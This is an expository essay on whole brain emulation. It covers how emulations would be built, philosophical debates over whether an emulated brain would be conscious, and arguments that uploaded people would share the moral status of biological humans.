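# Moral Status and Civil Rights for Emulated Minds, Human and Animal

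## Brain emulation and moral status: the basic ideas

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software, in enough detail that the software behaves as that brain would. The resulting program is also called an emulation. An upload is an emulation of a particular person, which engineers would build from a scan of that person's brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, thought the technology worth studying even if it was unlikely to succeed, because copyable brains might have an immense effect on the economy. They postponed discussion of the ethics. The ethical question is what people would owe to any mind inside such a program. The answer may be very different for an emulated human than for an emulated worm.

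### From a brain to a running program

Brain emulation starts with a scan. In current methods, researchers preserve an animal's brain chemically after death, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope. The images show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The procedure destroys the brain, so no living original would remain if a person were scanned this way. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) also call for recordings of neurons at work in the living animal, since researchers cannot determine firing rates or the properties of each synapse from wiring alone.

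Modellers then turn the data into equations for how each part of the brain changes over time. A simple model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, while a detailed one tracks the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that emulating a brain requires a full list of its parts and the local rules that govern them, but only a modest understanding of how the whole brain produces thought. If they are right, a team could build a working emulation and still not know whether it feels anything.

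Last, a computer runs the model and connects it to a robotic body or to a simulated body in simulated surroundings. The model receives sensory signals from the surroundings, its motor output moves the body, and the modellers compare the behaviour with the original animal's. If all goes well, the software has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain", in the words of a definition by Sandberg that Chomanski (2022) quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability*.

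### What counts as an emulation

Causal structure is what separates an emulation from something that only acts like a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule f takes the brain from one state to the next, and the rule g turns each state into behaviour. A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, the states of the two systems can be paired one to one so that F is the same rule as f.

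An emulation can't be expected to match its original brain exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between the brain and the model can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest aiming for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload would then do something its original might well have done, though not necessarily what the original would have done.

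A model's size does not indicate whether it passes this test. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation's builders took the biological detail from general databases of cell types and connections, so it could not have the memories or habits of any individual mouse.

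A chatbot that imitates a dead person fails for a different reason. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

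Trained AI systems in general are a separate case. Their engineers choose an architecture and adjust its internal numbers until the outputs score well, without copying a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short companion to the longer survey, calls brain emulations and trained AI systems fundamentally different despite their similar terminology. A trained system might have moral status on other grounds, but an argument from likeness to a particular brain would not establish it.

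Even a true emulation can succeed to different degrees. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a modestly successful emulation shows brain-like activity such as sleep and waking, a better one behaves like a typical member of its species, and a still better one keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. The higher levels are filling the original person's role in society, having the same kind of experiences, and being that person or a surviving continuation of them. Sandberg and Bostrom chose not to examine these higher levels. Much of the moral argument is about whether an emulation that reaches the lower levels would also reach the higher ones, which they did not find obvious.

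### What has to be true for emulation to work

Computability is a more important assumption for brain emulation than physicalism, which people usually name first. It holds that a computer can in principle calculate what a brain does, or that whatever the computer cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour. Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts. Sandberg and Bostrom call it convenient but not necessary, since on some non-physicalist theories an emulation would have a mind anyway.

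Brain emulation depends most on the assumption of scale separation, which holds that there is a level of detail below which nothing affects the workings above. Computers have such a level, since one can predict what a program will do from its bits without following the electric currents in the chip. Predicting a turbulent fluid, however, requires simulating the fine detail as well. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation is infeasible. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts guessed that the right level lay between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry of their metabolism, though two suspected that early emulations would have to simulate the states of protein complexes.

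Scientists must also understand the parts at that level well enough to model them, and have computers that can run the model. For an emulation to have a mind, the same mental state must also be able to occur in different materials. Chomanski reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the particular electrical and chemical activity of living neurons. Sandberg replies that emulation is itself a research programme for testing such doubts. That seems fair for computability and scale separation, because an emulation should behave wrongly if either assumption is false. It is less reassuring about consciousness, because an emulation could behave perfectly without settling whether it is conscious.

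Practice was far behind theory in late 2026. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has had a wiring map since 1986, and models of it reproduce some basic behaviours. Yet according to a 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even the worm's. The largest complete map, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Such a map omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse, among much else. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, denies that anyone has uploaded a fly, although the startup Eon Systems has claimed a fly emulation in a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate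 a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. That looks optimistic, since the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in the 2025 survey was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a newer estimate of about five years and $100 million for the map alone, without the emulation. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating it is a few decades away.

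### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Smashing a neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour, but kicking the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog, on most views. Philosophers call any being with moral status a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. Most adult humans are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. An upload that thinks as its original did would presumably be an agent too, but an emulated worm could be at most a patient.

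Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or relief. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Hedonists think welfare consists entirely of good and bad experiences. Others add the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as friendship and achievement. On these views, a being that feels nothing might still have welfare.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed the capacity to suffer, and Peter Singer and many other defenders of animals have followed him. They reason that if nothing can feel good or bad to a being, it is hard to see how anything we do could be bad for it. This criterion easily covers babies and most familiar animals. But it seems to exclude an imaginary creature that is conscious and has projects it cares about but never feels pleasure or pain, and many people would hesitate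 to destroy such a creature for convenience.

Immanuel Kant based moral status on rational agency, the ability to set one's own ends and guide one's conduct by reasons. His account explains well why consent matters and why it is wrong to manage a competent adult for her own good. A serious drawback is that it excludes babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities, who lack this ability. Kant accepted that it also excludes animals. He held that cruelty to a dog is wrong because it makes people cruel, not because it wrongs the dog. Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, disagrees and argues on Kantian grounds that people owe duties to animals directly.

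In the 1980s, Tom Regan proposed a standard for moral status that falls between the capacity to feel and the capacity to reason. His standard is being the subject of a life, which means having beliefs, desires, memories, some sense of the future, and a welfare of one's own. He held that all such subjects have equal inherent value, regardless of intelligence. He was confident that normal mammals aged one year or more qualify. An upload with a mind like its original's would easily qualify, while a worm almost certainly would not.

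Relational accounts, which Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have applied to robots, base a being's moral status on how others live with it and respond to it, instead of on what it is like inside. An upload would already have children, friends and colleagues, who might go on treating her as the person they knew. The account captures something real about how people come to recognise one another, but as a theory of status it implies that a group everyone else shuns would lose its standing through the very treatment that wrongs it.

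These answers can be combined. One could hold, for instance, that sentience is enough for some moral status and that rational agency adds further claims. Complexity is not one of these answers, though people often appeal to it. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recalls switching off an office computer one evening and wondering whether this had killed the neural network running on it. Sandberg decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria underfoot, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about. Complexity has no obvious moral weight of its own, since even a weather model is very complex, so it is best taken here as a rough sign that sentience or agency may be present.

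### Moral, legal and civil rights

Even if we know what gives a being moral status, we need further argument to establish which rights it has. A moral right is a claim that holds whether or not the law recognises it. For example, a prisoner has a moral right not to be tortured, even in a state whose courts permit torture.

A legal right exists because a legal system grants it. A company can sue a supplier who breaks a contract, though hardly anyone thinks a company matters for its own sake. Lawyers call anything that has legal rights and duties a legal person, and distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from juristic persons such as companies.

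Civil rights are the legal protections and powers that members of a society have. They include the rights to own property, make contracts, sue in court, and vote. Of these, voting will cause the most trouble for uploads.

A being can have moral status without having every legal or political right. Cruelty laws protect dogs, but in most countries a dog cannot sue under them. British women had moral status and many legal rights before 1918, when Parliament first let some of them vote in parliamentary elections. A foreign resident can usually own a flat and take a landlord to court without having any say in who governs. So if an emulation turns out to be a moral patient, that fact alone supports something like a rule against cruelty, but the case for letting it own property or vote needs further premises.

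### Two cases

Suppose a woman agrees to a brain scan at the end of her life and dies from it, and some weeks later her emulation is running. She remembers her wedding, recognises her children, and asks to keep her house and her vote. If she has the mind she appears to have, she has moral status under each of the accounts above, and it would seem odd for her to lose her home because she now runs on different material. But engineers can copy her, and a second copy could ask for the same house and another vote.

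If a laboratory emulated a roundworm and ran it a thousand times faster than life, the worm's three-week lifespan would take about half an hour, and the laboratory could repeat it as often as it liked. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain, and a worm with only 302 neurons may feel nothing at all. If the emulation does feel something, however faint, repeated runs could produce a great deal of that feeling over a weekend.

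## Would an emulated brain be conscious?

A being is conscious if, in philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. Sentience requires consciousness, so nobody could hurt an emulation that experienced nothing, even if it screamed. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 experts, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that a computer system with subjective experience is possible in principle. The question covered all kinds of computers, but two of the respondents' reasons apply most directly to emulations. One was that a brain seems special because of how it functions, not what it is made of. The other was that engineers could in principle turn a brain into a machine gradually.

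### The argument from causal organisation

The case for a conscious emulation has three premises:

1. A working human brain produces consciousness.
2. It does so because of its causal organisation (how the state of each part depends on the states of the others), and anything with the same organisation would produce consciousness too.
3. An emulation has the same causal organisation as the brain.

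It follows that the emulation is conscious. Few people dispute the first premise, and accepting it does not require physicalism.

The second premise comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The belief that it is raining is the state that rain normally causes and that leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. This view is plausible for beliefs but less obvious for the look of green or the feel of a headache, so defenders of the second premise need an argument that also covers experience.

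The third premise seems true by the formal definition of an emulation. But that definition requires only a mathematical match, and the computer's physical parts may affect one another very differently from the way neurons do. The philosopher John Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth reject the second premise, while supporters of integrated information theory reject the third for emulations that run on ordinary computers.

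### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known defence of the second premise is a thought experiment about brain surgery in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) Chalmers supposes that the premise is false, which means that a silicon copy of a man's brain could have the same organisation but experience nothing.

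Suppose the man is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the signals the neuron would have sent. Then they replace the neuron next to it. The two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeons remove the converters between them. They continue until no neurons remain. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the man behaves throughout as he would have without the surgery, and he goes on admiring the uniforms.

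By assumption, the patient has rich experiences at the start and none at the end. If his consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would take him from a full field of experience to nothing, and the surgeons could switch his experience on and off by swapping that neuron in and out. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has a break of this kind.

The alternative is that his consciousness fades. Halfway through, the man, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink where he used to see red and feel a twinge where he used to feel a headache. He would still say and judge that the red is vivid and his head is throbbing. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experiences would not fade and the silicon copy would be conscious.

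Searle had described the halfway stage differently. In his version, the patient notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice report a red object in front of him. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons would have done. That seems right, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

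The fading argument leaves open the possibility that the silicon copy has different experiences, perhaps blue where the man sees red. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument. He divides the replacement into ten equal steps. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. He then imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth of the brain as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on the man's desk changes colour in his experience. But his organisation is the same in both positions, so he never reacts to the change or even notices it. Chalmers considers this even harder to accept than Joe's case. He admits that the argument can't exclude very slight differences, or the possibility that a change of speed alone alters experience.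 He thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to have this effect, though the possibility would matter for an emulation that ran much faster than a biological brain.

Ned Block, another philosopher of mind, objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, it will change as the material changes, and a person can undergo a change in experience without experiencing the change. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, similarly argues that because the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals in both positions of the switch, it isn't absurd that introspection would miss a real difference. This objection is strong because our evidence that attentive people notice large changes in their experience comes from ordinary brains, where such changes go along with changes in function, and the thought experiment deliberately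 separates the two.

Other critics deny that the chips could do what neurons do. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao point to the chemistry of real neurons. Nitric oxide, for example, acts as a signal by diffusing straight through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Chalmers replies that his principle concerns only systems that share the brain's organisation, so if silicon cannot share it, silicon copies are not counterexamples. This reply protects the principle but does not show that a silicon copy would be conscious. The objection is somewhat weaker against an emulation than against a chip, because an emulation does not have to fit into living tissue and can compute the nitric oxide along with the neurons. The question then is how much chemistry the program must include.

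Chalmers's silicon brain has one chip for each neuron, whereas an emulation on an ordinary computer would use a few processors to update the simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers addresses this difference by imagining another series of small changes. A tiny person who follows the neuron's rule replaces each neuron, then these people gradually take over one another's jobs, with written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. He argues that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, so does the experience. The case for consciousness in an emulation on ordinary hardware depends more on this last step than on the surgery.

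### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle thought it obvious that a system of water pipes could carry out the same steps as a brain without being conscious. Chalmers answers that it seems just as strange for a mass of neurons to be conscious, so intuition is a poor guide here. Seth's version of the objection relies less on odd examples. Simulating a process is generally not the same as having it. A computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything, and as Seth notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. A simulation of a conscious brain therefore need not be conscious.

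The usual reply is that simulation does reproduce some processes. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding seven and five really adds them. Seth accepts this, and holds that a simulation produces the thing simulated when that thing is itself a computation. The two sides therefore agree about storms and sums, but disagree about which of them consciousness resembles. The examples can't settle that disagreement. Water is part of what we mean by a storm, but nobody has shown that any particular material is part of what we mean by pain. Saying that the simulated storm would wet the simulated people in it doesn't help either, because, as Seth notes, that assumes simulated people can feel.

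Seth gives further reasons to think that simulating consciousness, like simulating a storm, would not produce the real thing. He distinguishes functionalism in general from computational functionalism, the narrower view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. A computation consists of steps in a certain order, and it remains the same computation whether a microsecond or a million years passes between them. Brains work in continuous time, with chemicals and electric fields that a digital program can only approximate. So experience might depend on features of a brain's organisation that a program could not reproduce.

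Seth also draws on work by Alexander Ororbia and the neuroscientist Karl Friston on mortal computation, which is computation inseparable from the hardware that performs it. Ordinary software can outlast any particular machine, but only because machines spend energy correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. Because brains use very little energy, Seth infers that whatever they compute is probably tied to their tissue, in which case an emulation would run a different computation with similar results. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution produced portable software, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on what an emulation would leave out.

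In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth makes a related argument against people who hope to upload themselves. If uploading requires an extremely detailed model of the brain, he argues, that suggests something besides computation matters. This inference seems too quick. The detail might matter only because the relevant organisation is itself very fine, and a program could still reproduce that organisation.

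### Does consciousness require life?

Seth himself holds biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by guessing at the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guesses that turn out wrong. On this theory, our experience is the brain's current best guess. Some guesses are about the state of the body, such as its heart rate or blood oxygen, and the brain uses them to keep the body alive. Seth suggests that we feel these guesses as emotions and moods, which would explain why moods feel good or bad.

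Every neuron also keeps itself alive by constantly rebuilding its own material, which a computer does not do. Friston's free energy principle treats maintaining a cell and correcting a perception as versions of one process, in which a system keeps itself within the states it can survive in. Seth argues that if this is correct, there may be no dividing line in a brain between the computation and the material that carries it out.

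Feeling is plausibly linked to the regulation of the body, and this link bears directly on sentience. But an emulation could regulate a simulated body. Seth needs the further claim that the metabolism must be real, and he acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument for it and that his is a minority view. He observes that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all of those things also evolved on Earth, so the pattern doesn't show which shared feature matters. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) reasonably asks defenders of such views to identify what the living material does that consciousness requires.

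Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober approach the question through astronomy. In Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, they propose that humans should not assume they are specially privileged in being conscious, just as astronomers do not assume that Earth has a privileged position in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, turn this into an argument about materials:

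1. The universe has contained, or will contain, at least a thousand species capable of complex goals, communication and cooperation.
2. These species differ substantially in their chemistry.
3. Some of those with a different chemistry are conscious.

The first premise needs only one technological civilisation per billion galaxies, far below the median scientific estimate of more than one per galaxy. Support for the second comes from chemists who have found thousands of alternative sets of amino acids that would work about as well as life's standard twenty, and from work on how silicon might enter the chemistry of life in sulphuric acid. The third rests on the Copernican principle. If only 2% of such species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20% were, there would be at least two hundred conscious species, and it would be odd if they all shared our chemistry.

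The argument is persuasive against the idea that consciousness needs human flesh and blood. It gives much weaker support to the idea that emulations could be conscious, because all the aliens in it are alive, and Seth already allows that life need not be based on carbon. Pober and Schwitzgebel both reject the neuron-replacement argument because they doubt that silicon could match a neuron closely enough. Pober would assume that present chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, but Schwitzgebel thinks that once we stop requiring our own chemistry, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon.

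### Detail below the neuron

Someone could accept that consciousness depends on the brain's organisation and still doubt that engineers will copy enough of it. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) raises this doubt about the wiring diagram, a map of the connections between neurons that leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. These chemicals can silence a whole circuit or alter its rhythm, and in the roundworm they act on every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can make a person calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering any connections.

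Mandelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to explain consciousness has two options. One is to remain a functionalist but move the relevant organisation below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. Emulation would then need much more data than its supporters expect. The other is to accept the biological theory, on which consciousness needs the brain's own machinery and so no program is conscious, however detailed.

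Block's case for the biological theory relies partly on an old experiment. Viewers briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then picks out one row, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve, and that consciousness therefore can't consist in being available for report, as one leading functionalist theory holds. Even if he is right, this counts only against that theory, not against functionalism as a whole. A good emulation would reproduce whatever happens in the brain when people see more than they can report.

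Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is a serious possibility, not that it is true. The argument about chemicals is convincing against anyone who expects a wiring map to be enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect that, and neither did most of the experts at their workshop. Another worry is that uploads without feelings would have no motivation and so would do nothing. But a program that did nothing would have failed as an emulation, whether or not it had feelings.

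### Why the chip might matter

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness depends on how much causal power a physical system, taken as a whole, has over itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes this kind of property as neither computational nor distinctively biological.

Theorists measure this with a quantity called Φ (phi). They work out how the parts of a system in its current state, alone and in combination, constrain the system's possible previous and next states. Then they cut the system in two at its weakest point and see how much of that structure the cut destroys. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system is only a collection of parts. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

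According to integrated information theory, a simulated brain has only a simulated Φ. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, compare it to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer. The computer itself is real, and its own Φ depends on how its transistors are connected. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would count as many tiny systems, each with very low Φ.

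Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through a small case to show how this happens. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes the result. Four logic gates wired into an integrated whole have a Φ above zero. A simple 117-gate computer can reproduce everything they do, yet the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero. Findlay and colleagues found that this held whatever the simulated system was doing, and they conclude that a computer might simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having that person's experience.

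*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small systems that go through equivalent sequences of states under the same overall rule, but whose parts affect one another differently. According to IIT, the systems differ in experience. If that is right, a program could match a brain's states closely enough to pass Sandberg and Bostrom's formal test for an emulation and still not be conscious.

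Under IIT, whether an emulated brain is conscious can depend on its hardware. Neuromorphic chips have physical circuits that act as neurons and affect one another much as neurons do. Tononi and Koch see no reason why a brain built this way, rather than run as software on a digital computer, could not come close to human consciousness. So if technicians moved an upload from neuromorphic hardware to an ordinary data centre, her consciousness could end without any change in what she said. IIT might even be compatible with Chalmers's view of the surgery as long as each chip affected the others as the neuron it replaced had. It might conflict with his view only when a few processors took over all the work.

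The evidence for IIT comes from brains. A magnetic pulse applied to the cortex of a waking person sets off a complex response across a wide area. In dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes simple and repetitive. This supports a connection between integration and consciousness, but the evidence doesn't test the claim about computers, because a functionalist can say that an emulation's simulated neurons are integrated in the relevant way. One of the theory's startling implications is that a light sensor attached to one bit of memory has a tiny amount of experience.

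*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to argue against IIT, since under IIT a person's consciousness could dwindle during the procedure while every report stayed the same. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* objects that we need not treat transistors as the basic units. Combinations of hardware variables might better capture the machine's own organisation, and the computer might be conscious at that level. This objection matters most if a system can be conscious at more than one level at once, which IIT rules out by allowing only the maximum to count.

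### What an emulation's own word is worth

An emulation is a stronger candidate for consciousness than a system built to talk like a person, for the reason Schwitzgebel and Pober give in their mimicry argument. When designers set out to reproduce the outward signs of consciousness, their design explains those signs, so we don't need consciousness to explain them. A chatbot trained on billions of human sentences will describe feelings because people do. An emulation's makers copy the brain's inner workings, and its talk about feelings results from those. If a feeling's causal role makes it a feeling, an emulation has feelings, whereas a chatbot may produce the same words through quite different processes.

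This advantage depends on how engineers build the emulation. If they can't measure some property of the synapses, they may adjust its value in the emulation until the program behaves like the original. The more properties they set this way, the more the emulation resembles a mimic.

It would be natural to wake the upload and ask her. Her answer would be much weaker evidence than it seems, and Bayes' rule shows why:

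odds that she is conscious, given her report = odds beforehand × P(report if conscious) ÷ P(report if not conscious)

A successful emulation says what the original person would have said. The original would have said she was conscious, so the emulation would almost certainly say the same, conscious or not, and her report barely changes the odds that she is conscious. Her reports are still a good test of the engineering. If the emulation said that colours looked grey or that music had stopped moving her, the team would have reason to think the copy was faulty.

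A defender of uploads could answer that her words have the same kind of cause as ours. When the living woman said that her back hurt, pain was one of the causes, and the emulation contains a counterpart to every cause. But Seth can reply that the counterpart is only a model of pain, which causes a model of complaint, just as simulated wind blows down simulated trees. So how much her testimony counts depends on whether we already accept the second premise. Chalmers predicts that if surgeons fitted his head with the switch from his own experiment, he would report no change and be more convinced than ever, but he grants that this would not be proof. A conscious upload would know she was conscious as well as anyone does, but an unconscious emulation of her would tell her family the same things.

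## The argument that an emulated person has the same moral status as a biological one

Suppose the doubts about consciousness are unfounded, and the woman who died in the scanner has the same kinds of experience after uploading as before. She enjoys her daughter's visits and is afraid of being switched off. It still takes an argument to show that she matters as much as her neighbour, who has his original brain. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) reports that the few philosophers who have written about artificial beings with human-like minds tend to think such beings would deserve much the same moral consideration as humans. An upload should be one of the easier cases for this view, because her mind is a copy of a human one.

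### Two principles of non-discrimination

*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) proposed two principles for comparing minds of different kinds. One concerns substrate, the material in which a mind is realised, and the other concerns ontogeny, how a being came into existence.

1. Substrate non-discrimination: If two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, but differ only in the substrate that implements them, they have the same moral status.
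2. Ontogeny non-discrimination: If two beings match in functionality and conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

Both principles are conditional. Seth could accept the first and still deny that an upload has moral status, because he doubts that she would have any experience. Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), which contains an early version of the principles, compared prejudice in favour of carbon to racism. The comparison is fair only if substrate, like skin colour, has no moral importance of its own, so it helps to look at cases.

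Suppose a stroke destroys half of a man's brain, and surgeons replace it with electronics that do the same work and support the same experience. He goes home, remembers his children's names and worries about money as before. If living tissue mattered for its own sake, he would have lost some of his moral status, and a hospital short of ventilators might have a reason to let him die before a patient with a fully biological brain. That is very hard to believe, and it would be no easier if a second stroke led the surgeons to replace the other half.

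Schwitzgebel and Garza use a gradual replacement like the one in Chalmers's thought experiment to argue about rights. If each artificial piece contributes the same to a person's psychology as the piece it replaces, and her relationships stay the same, she loses no rights at any step, so a wholly artificial being could have the rights of a human. Arguments by small steps often fail because small losses add up, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain, but here only the loss of living tissue adds up. A critic would have to say that the tissue itself matters and accept what that implies for the stroke patient.

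The ontogeny principle is easy to accept for a girl grown in a vat from a single cell and then raised by a couple. A harder case is a woman grown in a vat to adulthood and given memories of a childhood that never happened. She is mistaken about her past, but her pain is as real as anyone's, and torturing her would be just as wrong. Her origin does affect some of her claims, since she has no right to a house she only seems to remember buying. Origin can also affect status indirectly, through its effects on the mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a procedure that causes a fetus to develop without a brain. The child's status would be different because it had no mind, and a child who developed the same condition naturally would have the same status.

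An upload differs from her neighbour in both substrate and origin, so the argument needs both principles. Suppose technicians scan the woman's brain and, instead of running a program, grow a living brain with exactly the same structure in a vat. By the ontogeny principle, the vat-grown woman has the same status as the original. The upload differs from the vat-grown woman only in substrate, so by the substrate principle she has that status too.

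### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza's main argument is more general:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must account for this.
2. There could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect.
3. Therefore, there could be artificial beings that deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of humans.

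Few people would reject the first premise, since doing so would make ethics arbitrary. The second premise is only that such beings are possible, not that they would be computer programs or that anyone will build them. A conclusion about uploads requires a stronger version, that a faithful, conscious upload does not differ in any relevant respect from the person whose brain it emulates.

The stronger premise is in one way easier to defend, because a faithful copy of a human mind must be psychologically close to the original. But it also rules out a reply that Schwitzgebel and Garza can use. When a critic names a difference between AIs and humans, they can imagine an artificial being that lacks it. For instance, they answer the worry that AIs are easy to duplicate by noting that someone could build one as unique and fragile as a human. Uploads are copyable by nature, so their defenders have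 to show that being copyable does not lower a person's status.

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. Psychological properties include abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, and feelings, such as pain after an injury. Social properties are relationships, such as being someone's parent or a citizen of a country, whether or not the people involved recognize them. Past and future properties may also count, as may facts about what would have happened in other circumstances, which helps with cases such as a person with a brain injury. A body or a computer chip can matter a great deal, but only through its effect on these properties. For example, if digital hardware could not support consciousness, an upload would lack moral status on many theories because it would not be conscious.

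Their better reason for this view is that the well-known modern secular theories of moral status all appeal to properties of these kinds, although they disagree about much else. Bentham's capacity to suffer is psychological, and so is Kant's rational agency. Their other reason comes from science fiction. Thoughtful stories about robots, simulated people and conscious spaceships lead readers to care about how the characters think, feel and treat others, and to ignore what they are made of. This is weaker evidence, because a novelist can tell the reader what a spaceship feels. Schwitzgebel and Garza also warn that sympathy often follows superficial features. After watching Honda's robot ASIMO dance and chat on stage at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, although he assumed it was no more conscious than a laptop.

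### Species and created nature

Someone who thinks that full moral status belongs to human beings as a species can object that an uploaded person doesn't qualify. She has no cells and no working DNA, so she is arguably not a member of *Homo sapiens*, even though she remembers being one. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with a case in which some members of a society have artificial brains, and neither they nor their friends know it. They think it would be a cruel mistake to demote these people once someone discovered the truth. This seems right, because we would learn nothing new about what they could suffer or whom they loved.

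A better motive for the species view is the wish to protect people with limited abilities. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel thinks the fear that robot rights could erode human rights is justified, and that the main threat comes from the common practice of basing robots' entitlements on their individual characteristics. If a robot has rights because it can reason, somebody may ask why a human who cannot reason should have them. But we could protect these people without excluding uploads, by holding that either being human or having a mind like a human's is enough for full moral status.

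The philosopher Shelly Kagan offers another way to protect people with severe cognitive disabilities. In Kagan's view, such a person has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities because the process that produced the person came close to producing someone with typical human abilities. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) treats this view as a possible exception to the substrate principle. Kagan's reasoning would seem to help uploads too, since a faulty scan that produced an upload with severe brain damage would also have come close to producing a normal human mind.

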